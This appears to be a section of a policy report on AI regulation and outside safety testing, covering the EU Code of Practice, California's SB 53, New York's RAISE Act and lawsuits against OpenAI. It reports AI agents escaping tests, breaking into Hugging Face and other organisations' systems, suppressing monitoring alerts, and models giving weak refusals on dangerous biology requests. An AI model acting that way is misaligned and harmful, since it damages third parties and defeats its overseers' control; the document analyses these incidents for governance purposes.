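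In SecureBio's DNA-screening test, GPT-6.2 Astra looked no more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra as long as its classifiers were on. The word "known" could let a developer with a similar model honestly conclude that nothing important had changed and skip the outside test that would have revealed the weak refusals. OpenAI avoided this problem by having GPT-6.2 Astra tested, but a safer rule would require someone to test a new model's safeguards with the classifiers off before the developer could claim the exception.

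The Code also requires companies to support testing after release by giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe (Measure 3.5). Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow their disclosure procedures, and they normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This limit appears only in the rules for testing after release, so it doesn't cover tests before release, such as Relman's. His confidentiality agreement still prevented him from naming the chatbot months after he tested it.

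### What follows from a bad result

An evaluator who finds a serious weakness can't veto the release, and the chapter doesn't entitle the evaluator to a reply to the finding. The company must consider the finding when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must tell the AI Office whether and how the finding affected its decision. It must also give the office the evaluator's report if one is available and confidentiality agreements allow it (Measure 7.4).

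If a finding after release materially undermines the company's reasons for accepting the risk, the company must update its Model Report (Measure 7.6). SecureBio's later test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests, could be such a finding. The company judges first whether an update is needed, and the deadline of "a reasonable amount of time" is vague.

According to the Belfer Center, companies had publicly documented a specific response to few of the serious findings. The EU's rules could help, because officials should be able to see whether a company quietly repaired a weakness or ignored it. Everyone else would still not know unless the company or the evaluator published the answer.

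### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Some smaller companies on the list may have left out that chapter, which companies can do if they have no models with systemic risk and don't plan to build any.

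Meta hasn't signed the Code, and neither have the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. They have the same legal duties as signatories for any model with systemic risk that they offer in the Union. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign has to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the law. It could do this with a gap analysis, comparing its measures with the Code's one by one. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

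A company can withdraw its signature at any time, which limits what the Code can achieve on its own. A signatory that dislikes a measure can leave and argue that it complies with the law in some other way, though it would then have to persuade officials who knew it had just withdrawn.

### The Commission's powers

The European Commission's mildest power, described on its *Article 91* page, is to request documents and information. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk. The Commission's *Article 93* page also covers requests to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as a power to require specific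 actions. If a company promises a fix during talks, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can require of a company when evaluating its model. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights and source code, and potentially "all levels of access granted to employees". It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators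 are trying. No outside tester hired by a developer has comparable rights.

When it appoints experts, the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It doesn't have to reject people who have had such contracts. Doing so could rule out many experienced testers, because a few organisations do most of the outside testing and many of them have worked with developers.

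Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can also see the documents behind the findings, with confidential parts removed. Anthropic had no such opportunity before the American government's order against Fable 5.

The Commission can act faster under Article 5 of the regulation, which allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the AI Act by the company. A jailbreak alone wouldn't be enough, since the law doesn't require perfect safeguards. But Article 5 gives the company no minimum time to reply, so an interim order could come suddenly.

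These powers are only useful if the AI Office has people who can judge a model. In their 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting praised the office's technical staff but said it had too few, and recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people. They cited UK AISI, which has no law to enforce but had hired experts from the leading laboratories by paying well and recruiting quickly.

### The expected investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

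The first formal cases are likely to concern models that escaped from tests. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

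OpenAI's case concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's case concerns three organisations whose systems Claude entered without permission during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and given the model real internet access. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how the two have since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November.

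The scientific panel helped shape the questions, which also covered outside evaluation, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Panel member Yoshua Bengio co-led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. He knows better than almost anyone what the drafters intended, but a company that disputed their intentions might not see him as a neutral adviser.

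Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models on the market, because it exempts research and testing before release. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

That answer has a weakness. If the Act applies only after a model escapes, it did not require the company to prevent the escape. The company could be at fault under the Act only for what it did afterward, such as reporting the incident too late.

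The Commission has a better argument under the duty to assess systemic risks, which explicitly includes risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources seem to mean this duty when they describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. By signing the Code, both companies also promised to continue developing a model only if they judged its risks acceptable. They could reply that these duties apply only to models on the market or about to reach it, and an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. That defence would be weaker for any model already on sale when it escaped.

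Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. The Commission also has to consider the American reaction, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Neither company has been fined so far.

### Weak refusals two weeks before a launch

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is two weeks from launching a model. An outside evaluator reports that the model refuses only 10% of dangerous biology requests with the classifiers off and all of them with the full safeguards on.

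| Decision | Who makes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What the test shows | The evaluator | Appendix 3.5 |
| Whether the risk is still acceptable | The company | Measure 4.1 |
| Whether to repair, restrict or postpone the model | The company | Measure 4.2 |
| Whether the repaired model is good enough | The company, after a new assessment | Measure 4.2 |
| Whether the company's reasons are adequate | The AI Office, normally at or after launch | Measures 7.2 and 7.7 |
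| Whether to block the model urgently | The Commission | Article 5 of the 2026 regulation |
| Whether to impose a fine | The Commission, after hearing the company | Article 101 of the AI Act |

The classifiers stopped every request, as the company's executives will probably point out, but the safety margin has to allow for people getting past them. The model would then help nine times in ten. If the framework treats trained refusals as a necessary second layer, the company can't honestly call the risk acceptable until it has repaired them. It can go ahead more easily if the framework relies on the classifiers alone, provided it can show that they are hard enough to get past.

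A lot therefore depends on the criteria the company wrote into its framework before it saw the test result. It had to approve that framework at least two weeks before the launch. It could still try to loosen the criteria, but it would have to record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, which would be awkward just after a bad test.

Two weeks may be enough for a repair, since OpenAI supplied updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra a week after SecureBio's first findings. The company in this example may reuse the parts of its assessment that are still valid, but the old refusal results don't apply to the repaired model, so the evaluator should repeat the refusal test. The company should postpone the launch if there isn't time to do so.

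The AI Office might not hear about any of this before the launch. It already has the company's framework and knows that the model exists, but the Model Report isn't due yet, and the Code doesn't require anyone to warn it early. The evaluator could contact the office if its contract allowed. Officials could then ask questions, but to block the launch they would need signs of a breach, and the company could argue that the law doesn't yet apply to an unreleased model.

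If the company launches on time and the AI Office accepts a late report, officials will first read the company's own account of how it weighed the finding. The evaluator's report could follow up to three weeks later.

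## State laws and lawsuits in the United States

California has regulated frontier developers since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. Both states require a company to follow the safety framework it has published, but neither assigns an official to decide whether that framework is strict enough. A court may have to decide after something goes wrong, and an outside tester's warning could then be evidence against a company that ignored it.

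### What California's SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the framework must explain "whether and how" the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks, those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law's list of ways this could happen includes expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The list doesn't include advice on poisoning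 one's parents, so most of the ChatGPT conversations that the Wall Street Journal described would fall outside the law.

When the company releases a model, it must disclose in a published report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

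Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the public can't obtain any of these reports through a records request, but that the office will publish anonymised totals from 2027.

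The law forbids retaliation against employees who report dangers. Large developers must give staff an anonymous channel, and a whistleblower who wins in court can recover attorneys' fees, according to the National Law Review. These protections are for employees, so an outside tester like David Relman would probably have to rely on his contract.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the duties to publish and report. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, far less than the EU's maximum fines.

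SB 53 doesn't require companies to commission outside testing, or to act on the results if they do. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's own expert group had recommended independent audits. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have launched GPT-6.2 Astra without fixing the weak refusals that SecureBio found, unless OpenAI's own framework ruled that out.

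### What survived of New York's RAISE Act

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A bad result from an outside tester would have been good evidence that a release broke the law.

The legislature and Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban in their negotiations, according to the encyclopaedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Consistent with this, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes Hochul's amendments as a complete rewrite, largely to match California's language. Some legal summaries from the winter still describe the old text, including Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), which lists a duty to implement safeguards against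 unreasonable risk.

Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026).

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| When does it take effect? | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Must large developers publish and follow a framework? | Yes | Yes |
| How soon must they report an incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
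| Does it protect staff who report dangers? | Yes | Summaries disagree |
| Does it require outside audits? | No | No |
| Does it ban releases that pose an unreasonable risk? | No | No |

New York's bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors every year, but lawmakers dropped this too. MultiState reports that lawmakers removed the whistleblower protections, while AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists them as part of the law.

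The final act also forbids false or misleading statements. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the items required of all developers, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A reader could not learn from these items whether anyone had tested the model for help with pathogens.

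### Two early tests of SB 53

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards because the company had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, and that those safeguards were missing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't.

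OpenAI based that conclusion on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought OpenAI should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted that it hadn't followed it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

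The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that the company both wrote and interprets. A prosecutor can check a High model's safeguards against a framework that lists exactly which ones it needs, but if the wording is vague, the company's internal committee can decide what it meant after the release. Punishing broken promises therefore gives company lawyers a reason to make the next framework vaguer, and SB 53 sets few minimum standards that would prevent this.

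SB 53 didn't help either when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The state said the attack didn't meet the threshold for a mandatory incident report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had earlier written SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and Wiener told Pho that the governor should have signed it.

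### Attempts to override the states

Congress could replace state AI laws with a weaker federal law. In July 2025, it rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing them. That November, supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). Congress passed the defence bill without the measure.

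On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court. The dispute was still unresolved in September 2026, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to leave strong state laws alone.

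### How a warning becomes evidence

Even without an AI law, people harmed by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence. They generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused their injury. Courts don't expect a company to guard against dangers a reasonable person wouldn't have foreseen. If an outside tester has reported a danger to the company in writing, it is very hard for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

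A warning can also change which precautions were reasonable. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand gave a famous version of the test, under which a precaution is worth demanding if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of that harm.

Suppose a weakness in a model's refusals would cost $5 million to repair, including the cost of delay, and an attack that exploited it would do $10 billion in damage. If the company reasonably puts the chance of such an attack at one in 100,000, the expected damage is $100,000, and the company can defend not making the repair. Then an outside tester reports that the model almost never refuses, which raises a reasonable estimate to one in 1,000. The expected damage is now $10 million, twice the cost of the repair. In real cases nobody knows the probabilities, but a jury can easily follow the comparison.

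The detail of the warning matters because a company can't work out what to repair from a statement that AI might be catastrophic. SecureBio specified a test, a version of the model and a refusal rate in its finding.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

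The complaint cites two laws on its first page, and SB 53 isn't one of them:

- **Unfair competition.** The state says OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight during testing, and that it broke its own internal policies.
- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that harms a whole community. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains.

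Evidence that someone had warned OpenAI about a weak test environment would support both claims. It would make the testing look less reasonable and any later assurance about strict controls look dishonest. The New York Times reported that two employees warned executives about security months before the attack, so the state could start by investigating those warnings.

OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these incidents were not necessarily cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding the details and answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

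OpenAI's main public response is that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant, but it is a risky defence, because OpenAI could have foreseen a problem that every laboratory has identified. OpenAI also told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

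Some of the evidence in the state's complaint comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The suit demands more openness, but a less candid company would have given prosecutors less to quote.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it names. Each entity would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order requiring monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

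Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side has to hand over evidence before trial. Outsiders have had no other way to find out which warnings OpenAI received and what it did about them. A settlement could end the case before much of that evidence becomes public. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

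The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. Its complaint relies on Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect in January 2026 and stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

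### Florida's request for outside approval

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, asked a judge on 28 September 2026 for a temporary order that would forbid OpenAI to develop new models without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The order would give an outside party a veto over new models, which SecureBio and UK AISI have never had.

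The request is part of a suit that Uthmeier filed on 1 June against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). Most of the suit concerns harm to children and to people whom ChatGPT allegedly helped hurt themselves or others. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

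In seeking the injunction, Uthmeier relied heavily on people who know OpenAI well. Paul Christiano, a board member of the company's nonprofit foundation, had said that month that he didn't think OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that Uthmeier also used a warning by Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the company. California's complaint quotes another sentence from Christiano's statement. Such people are credible, but they were speaking after the Hugging Face attack and about AI development in general, so their statements are better evidence about future disasters than about that attack.

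OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also said it would work with Florida on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. The pause weakens the case for an emergency order, but OpenAI alone decides when to end it.

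The judge had not ruled by the end of September, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, so the request evidently hadn't stopped its work by then. The press accounts don't specify who would approve a new model or by what standard. The order would have to settle both points, because otherwise OpenAI could comply by hiring the most lenient tester.

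### What would carry over to dangerous knowledge

Both states' complaints about lost control concern what AI agents did on their own. In a case about dangerous knowledge, the harm would usually come through a criminal who asked a model for help and then used that help.

Much of the reasoning would still apply. If a tester had warned a developer that its model explained how to spread a pathogen, and an attacker later used that kind of advice, the developer could hardly claim surprise. A confidentiality agreement like Relman's wouldn't normally stop a court from ordering the tester to give evidence. If the developer had told the public that its safeguards were strong, it might also be sued for deception. Section 1714.46 would prevent the developer from blaming the model's autonomy, but it could still dispute foreseeability and causation.

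Causation would be hard to prove. Hugging Face can trace the break-in to OpenAI's agents, but the family of someone killed by a virus would have to show that the model's help made a difference. The developer would argue that the information was already public, and it could cite the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better overall than novices without it. Even if a tester's warning showed that the company knew about a danger, a court could still find that the attacker would have succeeded without the model.

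Florida's suit against OpenAI comes close to this problem. Police say ChatGPT advised the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University on weapons, ammunition and where on campus he could kill the most people. OpenAI has said that the chatbot answered his questions and didn't encourage him. If the court accepts that argument, developers will have a strong defence whenever a user asks for dangerous facts without saying why.

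Negligence suits also come too late to prevent a catastrophe, because someone has to be harmed first. Public nuisance and unfair competition claims let a state act earlier. This is one reason California's case matters for biological risks, even though it is about hacking.

California objects in its complaint that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments. This argument could do damage if a court applied it carelessly, because SecureBio needed a model without safeguards for its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. An order to keep experimental models properly contained would be sensible, but an order to leave every safeguard on would prevent such tests.

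### Protection for developers who test and repair

A company has a reason not to ask for a tester's report if the report can be used against it. SecureBio proposes to reverse that incentive with a safe harbour, which would give developers some protection from liability if they submit their models to independent tests and deal with the risks found. It also proposes that the federal government require independent biological tests for any model the government buys or uses. SecureBio would gain work from both proposals.

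Virginia is considering a milder version. A 2026 law requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study "independent verification organisations". Developers could choose to submit their systems to these expert bodies, which would check them against safety benchmarks and give a seal of approval to those that passed.

Developers might shop for a lenient verifier. Suppose a model has ten serious weaknesses. A strict verifier would find eight of them, which would cost $40 million to repair. A lenient one would find two, which would cost $10 million. If both certificates bring the same legal protection, the company saves $30 million by choosing the lenient verifier, but six more weaknesses go unrepaired, and the victims of an attack would find it harder to sue. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that paid them could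 take their business to whichever agency gave the better rating.

A safe harbour could still be worth having if the developer didn't choose the verifier. A public body could license verifiers, assign one to each model, retest a sample of approved models, and drop verifiers that repeatedly missed problems. The protection should cover only the dangers the verifier examined, so that a good biology result wouldn't shield a company whose AI agents break into someone's computers. The company should lose the protection if it hides relevant information or releases a different version from the one that passed.

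Somebody would also have to decide whether a repair was good enough. SecureBio's proposal protects developers that "address identified risks", and a company could claim to have done that by training its model on the questions it failed. The verifier should decide after testing the repaired model on questions the developer hasn't seen.

Granting legal protection also requires more caution than awarding a seal. Virginia could withdraw a seal as soon as it discovered that a verifier had been careless, but people injured by an approved model might already have lost their right to compensation. A state could reduce that risk by treating approval as evidence of reasonable care that victims may challenge in court, rather than as immunity. Developers would still have a reason to test their models, and victims would still have a viable claim if they could show that the verifier had been lenient.
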